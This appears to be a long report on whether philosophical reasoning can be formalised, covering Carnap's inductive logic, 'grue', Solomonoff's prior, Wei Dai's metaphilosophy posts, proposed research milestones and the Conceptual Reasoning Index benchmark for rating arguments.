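Carnap's example was "fish". People once applied the word to whales, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept because the animals it covers have far more in common. The new concept matched the old usage less closely, but it was fruitful enough to justify the change. A theory of philosophical reasoning could likewise leave out some of what people call philosophy, without anyone first having to discover the word's true boundary.

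Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication can change the subject. He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Turing's definition largely escapes the objection because it fits the cases that people already agreed on. A theory of philosophical reasoning is more vulnerable. Dai wants to know which arguments to trust, and even an exact theory of which arguments philosophers publish would not answer that question.

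### Carnap's inductive logic

In the same book Carnap tried to explicate the idea that evidence supports a hypothesis. Ordinary logic determines whether evidence e entails a hypothesis h. Carnap wanted a function c(h, e) that would use only the form of the two statements to give the degree to which e supports h when e doesn't entail h.

Take three ravens, each either black or not. There are eight possible descriptions of the group. If each gets a weight of 1/8, then seeing two black ravens leaves the chance that the third is black at 1/2, exactly where it began, and nobody ever learns anything. Carnap instead gave equal weight to the possible numbers of black ravens. Zero, one, two and three each get 1/4, and the descriptions with the same number share it. All three being black gets 1/4, while each of the three ways to have exactly two black gets 1/12. After two black ravens, the chance that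 the third is also black is

(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

The function now learns from experience by exact rules, but it gives almost no support to scientific laws. If there are N ravens and the first s are all black, the probability that every raven is black is (s + 1)/(N + 1). After 99 black ravens in a population of 999,999, that is one in ten thousand. In an infinite population it is zero, however many black ravens anyone sees. Carnap replied that people who use a law need confidence only in its next instance, and the function puts the chance that the hundredth raven is black at 100/101. Confidence in the next instance is reasonable to want, but it is not what he had set out to explain.

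In 1952 Carnap described an infinite family of such functions, which give different answers because they differ in how quickly they let evidence outweigh the starting assumptions. Logic alone was not enough to choose one of them. By contrast, several people trying to define calculability in the 1930s had arrived at the same class of functions.

### Grue

Nelson Goodman had already found a deeper problem. He first raised it in 1946 and gave its best-known version in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Choose a future date t. Call a thing "grue" if someone first examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses have the same form, but they make conflicting predictions about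 emeralds first examined after t.

Goodman showed that whether the definition of "grue" mentions a date, and so whether the word seems artificial, depends on the language one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen.

Carnap answered that inductive logic should start only from purely qualitative predicates. That excludes "grue", but the form of a statement doesn't show which predicates are purely qualitative, so somebody must specify them. Goodman instead favoured predicates that people have often used successfully in past predictions. Past use is a fact about the history of language, so in his solution, too, form alone doesn't determine support.

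Norton (2018) argues in *What Powers Inductive Inference?* that no universal formal theory of induction has succeeded. On Norton's view, facts about a subject justify the inductive inferences people make about it. For example, a few samples of bismuth can establish its melting point, because samples of a chemical element generally melt at the same temperature. An inference of the same form fails for wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton may be wrong about induction, but if philosophy works this way, there may be good methods for arguing about knowledge and other good methods for arguing about ethics, with no single algorithm behind them.

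### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff, who had studied with Carnap, tried a different approach to the same problem in 1964. He began with Bayes's theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e).

The theorem shows how to revise a probability but not which probability P(h) to start with. Solomonoff identified hypotheses with computer programs that print sequences of data, and gave a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. This is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin n times. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses start out more probable. (Programs must use a code in which none is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.)

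Suppose the data so far are 010101, and only three programs on some machine print a sequence that begins with these digits. Their lengths are invented.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 forever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1 forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 |
| Print 010101, then 110 forever | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 |

The weights are in the ratio 32 : 4 : 1, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 32/37, or about 86 per cent. If a 1 appears instead, the first program drops out, and the second has four times the weight of the third. The real calculation uses all of the infinitely many programs that fit the data.

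In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue for this as a general account of inductive reasoning. A strong theorem supports it. Let a forecaster's loss measure how surprising the actual outcomes were under its forecasts, so that an outcome it gave a probability of 1/2 adds one bit and an outcome it gave 1/4 adds two. Solomonoff's mixture gives every computable forecasting method some weight. If a method has weight 2⁻²⁰, the mixture always gives the data at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that the method gives them, so the mixture's total loss never exceeds the method's by more than 20 bits, however many outcomes they forecast.

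No computer can carry out the method exactly, because finding every program that prints the data would require solving the halting problem. A computer can only approach the right weights by revising them repeatedly, as a General Turing Machine does. Later researchers have tried to model reasoners with limited computing power more directly, for example with logical induction.

Program length also depends on the machine. The green hypothesis has the shorter program on a machine with a built-in instruction for "green", and the grue hypothesis has the shorter program on a machine with one for "grue". If c bits are enough to translate between the two machines in either direction, the weights they give a hypothesis differ by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. Enough data will outweigh this factor, but it is about 10³⁰ for c = 100, and emeralds examined before t fit both hypotheses equally well.

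A commenter on Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* thought the dependence on the choice of universal Turing machine was no more worrying than a sorting algorithm's speed depending slightly on the programming language. That comparison is fair for long-run performance, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to make one prediction from today's evidence.

### Does actual induction resist formalisation?

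Dai thinks the problem goes beyond the choice of machine. In a story from *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005), aliens offer to sell black boxes that they say solve the halting problem. Scientists test a sample in every way they can, and it never makes a mistake. Many people would start to believe the aliens. But an AI that uses Solomonoff's prior considers only computable worlds, so it gives the claim a probability of zero and attributes the box's record to chance.

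One could base the prior on a more powerful kind of machine that includes such boxes, but the same problem would then arise for an even more powerful box. Dai had earlier proposed measuring simplicity by the length of a description in set theory, which covers far more than computation does. But this still gives zero probability to a device that can determine whether any statement of set theory is true, because such a device has no finite description in the theory. Dai left open whether induction can't be formalised, nobody has found the right formalism yet, or people's intuitions about these cases are mistaken.

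In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) generalised the argument. Given any exact probability distribution P, one can pick an extremely small number with a short name and describe an object as "the first, in alphabetical order, to which P gives a probability below that number". This description is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give the object a fairly high probability, but by construction P does not. Any proposed prior therefore treats some simply described object as far too improbable.

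Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, replied that using Solomonoff's prior doesn't require assuming that the universe is computable. The prior only has to forecast nearly as well as any computable method, and human reasoning is presumably such a method. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* applied this to the aliens. The rule "If the box indicates that a program never stops, expect it not to stop" is computable, so the AI would learn to rely on the box even while giving no credence to what the aliens said about it.

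This is a good defence of the method as a way of making predictions. Dai answered that people can also hold and act on beliefs about quantities they cannot compute, and he saw no reason to stop looking for something better. If the aims of science include true beliefs about what exists as well as accurate forecasts, then the AI that trusts the box but denies that it is an oracle falls short of the first aim.

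In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai cites this problem as a flaw in our present understanding of science. Dai's goal of understanding philosophy as well as we understand science is therefore less demanding than it may sound. An idealised theory of philosophical reasoning would already be a large advance, even if it had known counterexamples and no computer could run it exactly.

### New results and patches

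Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, proposed a way to judge a research programme while its central ideas are still in dispute. In a 1970 essay he argued that every programme faces counterexamples and that its supporters may revise it. A programme is progressive if the revisions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if the revisions only account for what critics have already found. Newton's physics was progressive when Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet, which appeared on schedule after his death.

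Church's thesis did well by this standard. It implied that no later attempt to define calculability exactly would add functions to those already covered. Logicians went on to invent several very different formalisms, such as idealised machines with numbered registers and Andrei Markov's rules for rewriting strings of symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that all of them turned out to be equivalent to Turing's.

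Lakatos thought that Carnap's programme was degenerating, and its main revisions support his view. When Carnap's system gave laws zero support, he measured the support for their next instances instead. When Goodman produced "grue", he restricted the vocabulary. Each change dealt with the objection but led to no discovery elsewhere. Solomonoff's work did better because it produced a new result, a guarantee that its predictions will not fall far behind those of any computable forecaster. This guarantee holds even for subjects that Carnap's simple languages could not describe. But the theory has not resolved "grue", and Dai's attempts to extend it met the same kind of counterexample at each level.

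### Are these examples picked with hindsight?

People who want to make a vague subject exact naturally remember the attempts that worked. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the theory of AI safety, describes one in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. Philosophers argued for centuries about whether anyone can infer causes from observation alone, until Judea Pearl and others showed in the 1990s that mathematics sometimes makes this possible, and engineers turned the result into software. MIRI suggests that research on safe AI is moving along the same path. An optimist writing in 1950 could have described inductive logic in the same way, with Carnap's book as the mathematical stage.

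Nobody has a full list of the attempts to make vague subjects researchable, so we can't calculate a success rate and apply it to metaphilosophy. One of those attempts, the search for a definition of knowledge, has so far failed. Lakatos's standard can't fully answer the objection either. He admitted that a degenerating programme may recover, and Paul Feyerabend pointed out that without a time limit, the standard can never show that a programme should be abandoned.

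A fairer test considers only what people could have known at the time. An observer in Princeton in 1934 would have seen bad signs, since Church's logic had just turned out to be inconsistent and Gödel rejected the proposed definition. But the observer could also have known that the definition had needed no repairs, that it kept covering functions nobody had designed it for, such as subtracting one, and that Kleene had tried to refute it with the most dangerous known argument and failed. In 1950, a reader of Carnap could have known that his function gave no support to laws in an infinite world and that the "grue" problem had been raised four years earlier.

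The most useful early sign was how well a proposal withstood the first serious attempts to refute it. Expert opinion and the success of the larger theory around the proposal were both poor guides. Agreement between separately developed definitions was stronger evidence, but it came later, and it persuaded Gödel only after Turing had explained why they should agree. A precise question from outside, like Hilbert's, also helped because it gave people a use for the definition whether or not they liked it.

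Research on philosophical reasoning can't yet show most of these signs, good or bad. Like primitive recursion, Zagzebski's recipe for counterexamples may be an exact account of one small part of a larger activity. But nobody has proposed a general definition precise enough for a critic to look for counterexamples, as Kleene did in vain for Church's, or to find one, as Goodman did for Carnap's.

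## Which milestones could a research programme aim for?

Nobody seems to have published a list of milestones for a theory of philosophical reasoning. This table lists eight, roughly from modest to ambitious. They combine proposals from several people with some additions.

| Milestone | It passes if | It fails if | An empty way to pass | Claim it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | People who apply a definition separately sort samples of reasoning the same way, and get the clear cases right. | They disagree as much as people without the definition, or it misplaces clear cases. | Define philosophy as whatever philosophy journals print. | The concept covers everything. |
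| Measurement | Independent judges agree on the quality of arguments closely enough to tell a good theory from a bad one. | Their scores depend mainly on their own opinions or on the writing style. | Choose judges who all had the same teacher. | People can't recognise good philosophy. |
| Working part | An explicit procedure for proposing, evaluating or updating reproduces a known piece of philosophy from what came before it. | It needs the answer as an input, or people must pick the right output from thousands. | Write the known answer into the program. | There are no small problems to start on. |
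| Prediction | A model predicts considered human judgements that its builders didn't use, and beats a simple guess. | The simple guess does as well. | Test only cases on which everyone agrees. | Philosophy gets no feedback. |
| Agreement | Models built independently accept each other's answers, and still do as they improve. | They drift apart as they improve. | Build models that accept everything. | There is no correct way to philosophise. |
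| Transfer | Ways of reasoning that do best on checkable questions also do better on philosophical ones. | Success on checkable questions has no bearing on success in philosophy. | Compare a careful reasoner with a careless one. | Reasoning goes astray far from anything tested. |
| Cross-field | A method found on one philosophical problem solves others, and an argument shows beforehand where it should work. | Every new problem needs a new method. | Offer advice so vague that the user does all the work, such as "draw distinctions". | The meta level is no easier. |
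| Parity | People understand philosophy as well as they now understand proof or scientific inference. | Each counterexample forces a repair that explains nothing else. | Define good philosophy as whatever ideal reasoners would accept. | The subject is too ill-defined to research. |

Dai set the parity standard and divided reasoning into the three parts that the working-part milestone relies on. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested the tests behind the prediction and agreement milestones, and another described the route behind the cross-field milestone. The transfer milestone adapts a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman, recounted in *Can AI do philosophy?* by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Ruthenis offers a candidate definition for the boundary in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning essay on how to automate both. This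 report adds the measurement milestone and nearly all the pass and fail conditions.

### Drawing a boundary

Ruthenis defines philosophical reasoning as deriving a new "ontology", a compact set of concepts that divides some part of the world into pieces that people can study separately. Working out that chemistry is about molecules and reactions was philosophical in this sense. Applying an existing ontology is not, however hard it may be, so an engineer who turns the specification of a nuclear reactor into instructions for manufacturers is not doing philosophy.

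The definition excludes a lot of difficult reasoning, so it isn't open to the objection that it covers everything. Under this definition, Einstein's analysis of simultaneity was philosophical because it replaced the concepts physicists had used to divide up space and time, but working out how much a moving clock slows down was not.

Gettier's paper is harder to classify. Gettier used the ordinary concept of knowledge and proposed nothing to replace the definition he attacked. Ruthenis thinks that people search for ontologies partly by trying many and discarding the bad ones, and Gettier could count as discarding one. But chemists also discarded one when they gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released. Metals gain weight when they burn, so phlogiston would have needed negative weight in metals and positive weight in other materials. If discarding an ontology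 is philosophy, then weighing burnt metal may be philosophy too, and it seems clear that it isn't.

Ruthenis accepts some unusual members of the category, including string theory and founding a new kind of business, but reserves the name "philosophy" for dividing up reality as a whole. Gettier's three pages on a single concept hardly do that. So the definition seems too inclusive in its broad version and too restrictive in its narrow one. Still, a boundary milestone should expose definite errors like this, which someone could try to repair.

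### Scores, predictions and agreement

Another commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* thought that philosophers can make progress without certainty if they have a good predictor of which arguments are sound. One milestone would be to establish, by measurement, whether philosophers have such a predictor.

Moderate disagreement among judges need not prevent researchers from testing a theory against their scores. Suppose two judges' scores correlate at 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and their errors are independent. Then even a flawless theory of the quality they are both trying to judge could correlate at no more than √0.25 = 0.5 with either judge's scores. Averaging the scores of nine such judges raises the limit to about 0.87, but it does not remove a prejudice that all the judges share. The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a recent attempt at this sort of measurement.

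A prediction milestone doesn't require anyone to agree on quality, because the model only has to predict what people will conclude. Similarly, according to the abstract of a talk, *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (2025), Williamson wants philosophers to define concepts and also to build formal models that make testable predictions. It matters how a model compares with a simple guess, because a program can predict well without containing any theory. If nine readers in ten deny that Smith knows about the coins, a program that always prints "not knowledge" will be right about nine readers in ten.

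A model that accepts every answer would easily pass the agreement milestone, so each model should also have to reject some answers that researchers have deliberately made bad. The models must also be independent, since two language models trained on much the same text may agree because of that text.

Continued disagreement between models would be hard to interpret, because the models might be bad at philosophy or they might be good at it in a subject with no single correct approach. Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to converge if they are getting at the truth, but grants that an ideal Kantian, who judges acts by moral rules, might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, who judges them by the welfare they produce. Some philosophers deny that even an ideal philosophical community would converge. One argument is that philosophers disagree so much that their present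 methods would be hopeless if convergence were the aim. That won't persuade someone who accepts that present methods are hopeless. Lasting agreement would be easier to interpret, as long as the models had no shared ancestry to explain it.

### Generators

The commenter who hoped that philosophers would find generators claimed that if these procedures carried over from one field of philosophy to another, and there were good reasons to expect them to work on new problems, they "would then constitute a solution to metaphilosophy" and no further theory would be necessary.

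Zagzebski's recipe for Gettier cases has parallels outside the study of knowledge. In 1961 Paul Grice described a man who seems to see a pillar in front of him. There is one, but a mirror hides it and reflects another pillar just like it. His experience matches what is there, yet he does not see the pillar in front of him. In 1973 Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement that would fulfil the desire, but he didn't let go intentionally.

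In each of these cases, an account of knowledge, perception or action requires two things to match, and the philosopher describes a situation where they match but the connection between them is abnormal. This suggests that the method works because somebody can usually describe a match that comes about in the wrong way if the account can't rule such matches out. If so, the method should fail on any account that already specifies the right connection.

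A research team could test this on the historical record. Davidson first defended a causal account of action in 1963, the year Gettier's paper appeared. Someone who had extracted the method from Gettier's paper then could have predicted that simple versions of Davidson's account would face a case like the climber, which Davidson published ten years later. To avoid choosing only the successes, the team would list many definitions from other fields before applying the method to any of them, and count the failures too.

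But the method only refutes, whereas the commenter wanted generators that produce solutions. Millgram (2011), in *Relativism, Coherence, and the Problems of Philosophy*, observes that philosophy's established results are either negative, saying that some claim is false or some approach won't work, or conditional, saying what would follow if something else were true. A generator of counterexamples would therefore repeat one kind of success philosophers have already had, without producing the solutions they have mostly failed to find.

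The commenter's example, translating problems into standard forms and solving those, has a partial precedent in possible-worlds semantics, which logicians developed around 1960 and which applies the same mathematics to necessity, knowledge and obligation. On this approach, "necessarily P" means P is true in every possible world, "Anna knows that P" means P is true in every world compatible with what Anna knows, and "it ought to be that P" means P is true in every ideal world.

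Take the question whether someone who knows something must also know that they know it. Write w → v if world v is compatible with what Anna knows in world w. The principle holds for Anna exactly when this relation is transitive:

if u → v and v → w, then u → w.

The translation makes the question exact and shows what follows from each answer, but deciding whether the relation is transitive still requires thinking about knowledge. The translation also implies that Anna knows everything that follows logically from what she knows, which is true of nobody. Possible-worlds semantics transfers between fields far better than most philosophical tools, and its results are largely conditional in Millgram's sense.

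A cross-field milestone should therefore require that at least some of the results be solutions and that people other than the inventors can obtain them. It must also allow for failure, which we should expect if philosophy resembles induction as Norton describes it. Even a successful generator would depend on a philosophical argument that it will keep working, and people would have to evaluate that argument with the abilities they already have.

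### Parity with mathematics and science

When a commenter asked whether building better and better models would be enough, Dai wanted an understanding of philosophical reasoning at least on par with people's current understanding of mathematics and science, and ideally better. Dai didn't define how good that current understanding is, so the standard needs some interpretation before anyone can tell whether a research programme has met it.

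A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), whose position matches Dai's, said that understanding mathematics and science well lets people formalise them (at least imperfectly), make faster progress in them, and make AI better at them. Doing the same in philosophy could be a sign that we understand it equally well, but faster progress and better AI could also have other causes. Scientists get feedback from experiments whether or not they have a good theory of science, and developers can train a model on mathematics because a program can check the proofs. Understanding still helped in the second case, since nobody could have written the proof checker before logicians worked out what a proof is.

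Formalisation is the clearest sign of progress, and the standard for it differs between the two subjects. One online commenter described six stages, from having no idea how to do something to having a practical algorithm. The first stage with an algorithm allows unlimited computing power, and later stages reduce the requirement until a real computer can do the job. Solomonoff's method is at that first algorithmic stage, so a theory of philosophy would match it by reaching the same stage.

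Mathematics is far ahead of philosophy in one respect, because ordinary computers can check every step of a formal proof. But the rules of proof don't specify how to find a proof or which theorems are worth proving. In the three-part model, logic explains very well how to evaluate mathematical arguments but explains little about how to propose them. A theory that explained equally well how to evaluate philosophical arguments would match this part of mathematics, even if people still had to come up with all the new ideas.

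Updating may be the hardest part to bring up to the standard. Dai raised a version of this difficulty in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010). A machine that revises its probabilities by Bayes's theorem and maximises expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities, has no way to detect that its starting prior was wrong. People do notice such errors, or at least worry about them, as Dai did about Solomonoff's prior. So the best formal models of scientific reasoning leave out the reasoning people used to invent and criticise them, and a theory of philosophy would have to include that reasoning.

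*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* presents Williamson as holding that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and that it progresses through small contributions by thousands of researchers. The commenter asked why, in that case, philosophy has nothing like Solomonoff's method. Williamson could reply that kidney medicine doesn't either. Doctors rely on a general account of evidence, and perhaps philosophers can too. But it isn't obvious how to apply that account to Gettier's coin case. Solomonoff's method could learn to predict what philosophers will write about the case, but it doesn't determine whether they are right to drop the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Anyone who thinks the general account is enough could show this by deriving that verdict from it.

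Leahy proposed a very different sign of success in the discussion under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He thought someone who had solved metaphilosophy should be able to invent new forms of science very quickly, persuade billionaires to help, and build organisations that last for generations. New science would be impressive evidence, much stronger than persuading billionaires, which bad arguments can also do.

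### Forecasting the end of a definition

Imagine a researcher in 1962 who has a candidate theory and everything in print about knowledge, but has never heard of Gettier. What should the theory have implied about the next few decades? A boundary definition would have to count an attack on the definition of knowledge as philosophical and leave out Smith's counting of the coins. Judges who didn't know the sequel would have to rate Gettier's paper above most other papers on the same subject. These are fairly weak tests. The working-part and prediction milestones demand more, because the researcher would have to commit to forecasts such as these:

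- Someone will describe a belief that is justified and true only by luck.
- Most epistemologists will agree that it isn't knowledge, and will give up the definition instead of insisting that it is.
- The obvious repair, which forbids reasoning through a false step, will not end the debate.
- No later definition will win wide acceptance within fifty years.

Zagzebski's recipe would have produced the first forecast if it had existed then. It could also have predicted that repairs would be vulnerable, but it doesn't cover how people respond to the cases. Michael Clark suggested the repair about false steps in 1963. Alvin Goldman published a well-known objection to it in 1976, in which a driver looks at a real barn and believes it is one, unaware that the area is full of barn fronts with nothing behind them. His reasoning includes no false step. Philosophers have agreed less about whether he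 knows than about whether Smith does, so a good theory would have forecast weaker agreement for the barn than for the coins.

A harder test is to explain when philosophers gave up the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it shows the right time. Russell used the case to show that a true belief may fall short of knowledge. It can easily serve as a counterexample to justified true belief as well, but the definition remained in use until Gettier's paper in 1963. A theory that predicted philosophers would abandon the definition as soon as such a case was published would have been wrong for fifteen years. Perhaps Gettier succeeded because he quoted definitions by living philosophers and spelled out the assumptions that his argument needed. A theory of updating should be able to explain why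 those features mattered or, if they didn't, what made the difference.

Researchers would even have to define "collapse" beforehand, for example as a fall in the share of new papers on knowledge that treat justified true belief as sufficient. One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* cites this definition of knowledge as a rare consensus that lasted 2,300 years. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it was mostly critics who stated the definition, and if so, there was less of a consensus to collapse.

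A normative theory also has to cover whether epistemologists responded correctly. Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that the old definition might be right after all, because a simple and systematic account can be worth keeping even when it conflicts with some firm judgements about cases. Most of his colleagues disagreed, but the three forecasts about their behaviour can't show that he was wrong. Showing that would require specifying how many such judgements a simple definition can outweigh, and giving a reason that also applies to other definitions.

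More ambitious milestones would test whether separately built theories all accept the same response to Gettier, whether searching for lucky matches also finds errors in subjects with checkable answers, such as computer programming, and whether that search works on Davidson's account of action. All of these tests are easier to pass with hindsight. Anyone who builds a theory today knows how the Gettier debate went, and a language model trained on accounts of it has the same advantage. The debate is therefore useful for working out what a theory would have to cover, but an actual test should use obscure episodes or debates that are still going on.

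### Which milestones depend on others?

The milestones don't have to be reached in this order. A team can try to reproduce Gettier's paper without first drawing an exact boundary around philosophical reasoning, since hardly anyone doubts that the paper is philosophy. The boundary becomes necessary once someone claims to have a theory of all philosophical reasoning, because critics then need to know what counts as a counterexample.

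More milestones depend on measurement. Transfer needs it because researchers can't show that a way of reasoning does better on philosophical questions without some way to score the answers. The same is true of a cross-field method whose solutions nobody can yet confirm. Prediction can proceed independently, because people's conclusions are on record. Agreement should come after prediction, because two models could agree perfectly without being able to predict any human judgements, and their agreement would then be of no interest.

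A research programme could in principle reach parity without first reaching the measurement and prediction milestones, since Turing found his definition without measuring how well mathematicians agreed. But he could rely on their agreement about the clear cases. In philosophy, such agreement may have to come from those two milestones, if it comes at all.

### Would evidence of difficulty be a result?

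A failed attempt is some evidence that the problem is hard, as Dai says, but how much depends on how likely failure was anyway. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance that a milestone is feasible with present methods, and a capable team then fails to reach it. If such a team would have failed nine times in ten even at a feasible task, the probability of feasibility becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47 per cent.

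They have learned almost nothing from the failure. If a capable team would have failed at a feasible task only one time in five, the same calculation gives about a 17 per cent chance that the task is feasible. Failing to solve the whole of metaphilosophy would likewise teach researchers almost nothing, but a serious attempt at a working part could be informative even if it failed.

Failure to reach one milestone would be evidence about that milestone only. For example, prediction might still be possible even if judges couldn't agree on the quality of arguments. It would be more useful if several teams failed with different procedures for evaluating arguments while others succeeded at proposing them, because that would show where the difficulty lies.

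Dai also argues on theoretical grounds that philosophy is hard. If philosophy can solve every problem in some very large class, then it must be at least as hard as the hardest problem in that class, whether measured in computing time, years of human work or rounds of debate. A commenter objected that philosophy has to find out how to solve problems, but needn't solve the hardest ones itself. Chess supports the objection, because the rule for finding a perfect move is just to search every possible continuation, yet no computer could finish the search. Dai's argument would show that a complete algorithm for philosophy is slow to run, but the algorithm might still be easy to write down.

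A proof that no algorithm can do what people want from philosophy would be stronger evidence against a computational theory than any failed attempt to build one. Some philosophers have argued for something similar. Benson Mates, for instance, held that the traditional problems are perfectly intelligible but cannot be solved. His case rests on philosophical argument, though, and nobody has turned it into a theorem. Turing's proof that no algorithm solves Hilbert's decision problem depended on an exact definition of a mechanical method. A comparable proof about philosophy would also need an exact account of what solving a philosophical problem involves, and producing that account would be a large part of building a computational theory.

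## Can the quality of a philosophical argument be measured?

Most epistemologists accept Gettier's argument, although they have never agreed on what knowledge is. So people can sometimes agree that an argument is good without agreeing on the answer to the question it addresses. The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI) depends on this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published it with the AI company Anthropic in August 2026. To build the index, which scores AI models, the researchers rated more than a thousand arguments about philosophy and similar subjects. Their ratings are probably the best evidence so far on whether judges can agree closely enough to test a theory of philosophical reasoning.

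In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) use "conceptual reasoning" to mean reasoning about questions with little empirical evidence and no practical way to verify the answer, so people must rely heavily on argument. The researchers hope AI systems will help people plan for advanced AI, and much of that planning involves such questions. The index combines a test of how well models rate arguments, a test of whether their opinions are consistent, and a test of decision theory.

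### Rating objections

The test of rating arguments is called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). It contains 560 position texts, ranging from a single line to a long essay, and 1,461 critiques that try to refute them. People wrote some of the critiques and language models wrote others. The experts gave 2,140 ratings in all.

Each rating consists of seven scores between 0 and 1. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which describes an earlier release of LMCA, includes the full rubric:

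- Centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness: how much of what the critique says is true.
- Clarity: whether a reader who makes an effort can tell what it means.
- Dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument.
- Single issue: whether it keeps to one objection.
- Overall: how good it is, all things considered.

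Multiplying a critique's centrality by its strength gives the fraction by which it should reduce the confidence of a reader who had found the position compelling. Suppose someone argues that X and Y are independent, that each is 50 per cent likely to be true, and that either would establish Z. Z is then 75 per cent likely. If X were false, Z would be 50 per cent likely, which is a third less, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely, its strength is 1/2, and the product is 1/6. Recalculating the probability of Z gives the same one-sixth reduction, from 75 to 62.5 per cent. Raters start from this product, then adjust it for insight, clarity and mistakes to reach the overall score.

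Gettier's paper would score well on this rubric. It attacks the claim that three conditions are enough for knowledge, and the definition depends on that claim, so its centrality is 1. A rater who agrees that Smith lacks knowledge in the coin case would probably put its strength near 1 too. Weatherson, who thought a simple definition might outweigh a few firm judgements about cases, would presumably put it lower. Raters can't settle the disagreement by citing the majority of epistemologists, because appeals to authority add nothing to strength under the rubric. The rubric breaks the judgement into parts, but raters still have to decide how much an imagined case counts against a definition.

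### Do the raters agree?

To compare two sets of ratings, the researchers use a distance that gives most weight to the overall score. When the reference rater finds a critique reasonably clear, the distance is

0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|,

where Δ is the difference between the two raters' scores.

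One position in the dataset is that lack of money makes nobody less free, because only active interference by other people can reduce freedom. The critique uses the example of one person born without legs and another whose government removes their legs at birth. According to the critique, it seems odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave this critique a strength of 0.30, a correctness of 0.34 and an overall score of 0.35. Alex Kastner gave it 0.70, 0.90 and 0.70. They agreed on everything else, so the distance between their ratings is 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.56, or about 0.31.

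Most of their disagreements were smaller. The table compares Cooper's first ratings with those of three colleagues and of OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model in the earlier paper.

| Second rater | Critiques in common with Cooper | Average distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alex Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
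| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The researchers also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23, without seeing one another's scores. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours over two meetings, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. The raters' first scores differed from the group's final average by a mean of 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the rater, and their final scores by 0.058 to 0.069.

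People who argue for eight hours may converge for social reasons, whatever their instructions. But Cooper had also rechecked most of her ratings alone, before she saw anyone else's, and this reduced her distance from the eventual group average from 0.123 to 0.077. Some of that reduction occurred because the average includes her own scores, but the rest suggests that careful raters find many of the same mistakes independently.

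Most large disagreements arose because raters read the texts differently or expected different amounts of detail in a refutation. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion came to agree closely on its strength. This is encouraging, because the measurement milestone fails if scores depend mainly on the judges' own opinions. Only three disagreements remained large after the discussion. One concerned the critique about the person born without legs, which works only on readers who share a judgement about an imagined case. Gettier's argument depends on readers in the same way, but far more of them share the judgement it needs.

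### What would a perfect judge score?

LMCA scores a model by the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the correlation, so a model that rates every critique exactly 0.2 above the experts' average still scores 100. The score therefore doesn't reward a lucky guess about the average rating. In the earlier release, the average overall score was a little over 0.3, and only a few of the best models had a smaller mean squared error than a program that always printed that number. Such a program gets no credit under correlation because its ratings never vary.

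The experts make mistakes, so even a perfect judge would not match them exactly. If their errors are independent, the judge's correlation with them is again limited to the square root of the correlation between two experts, or about 0.85 when two experts correlate at 0.72.

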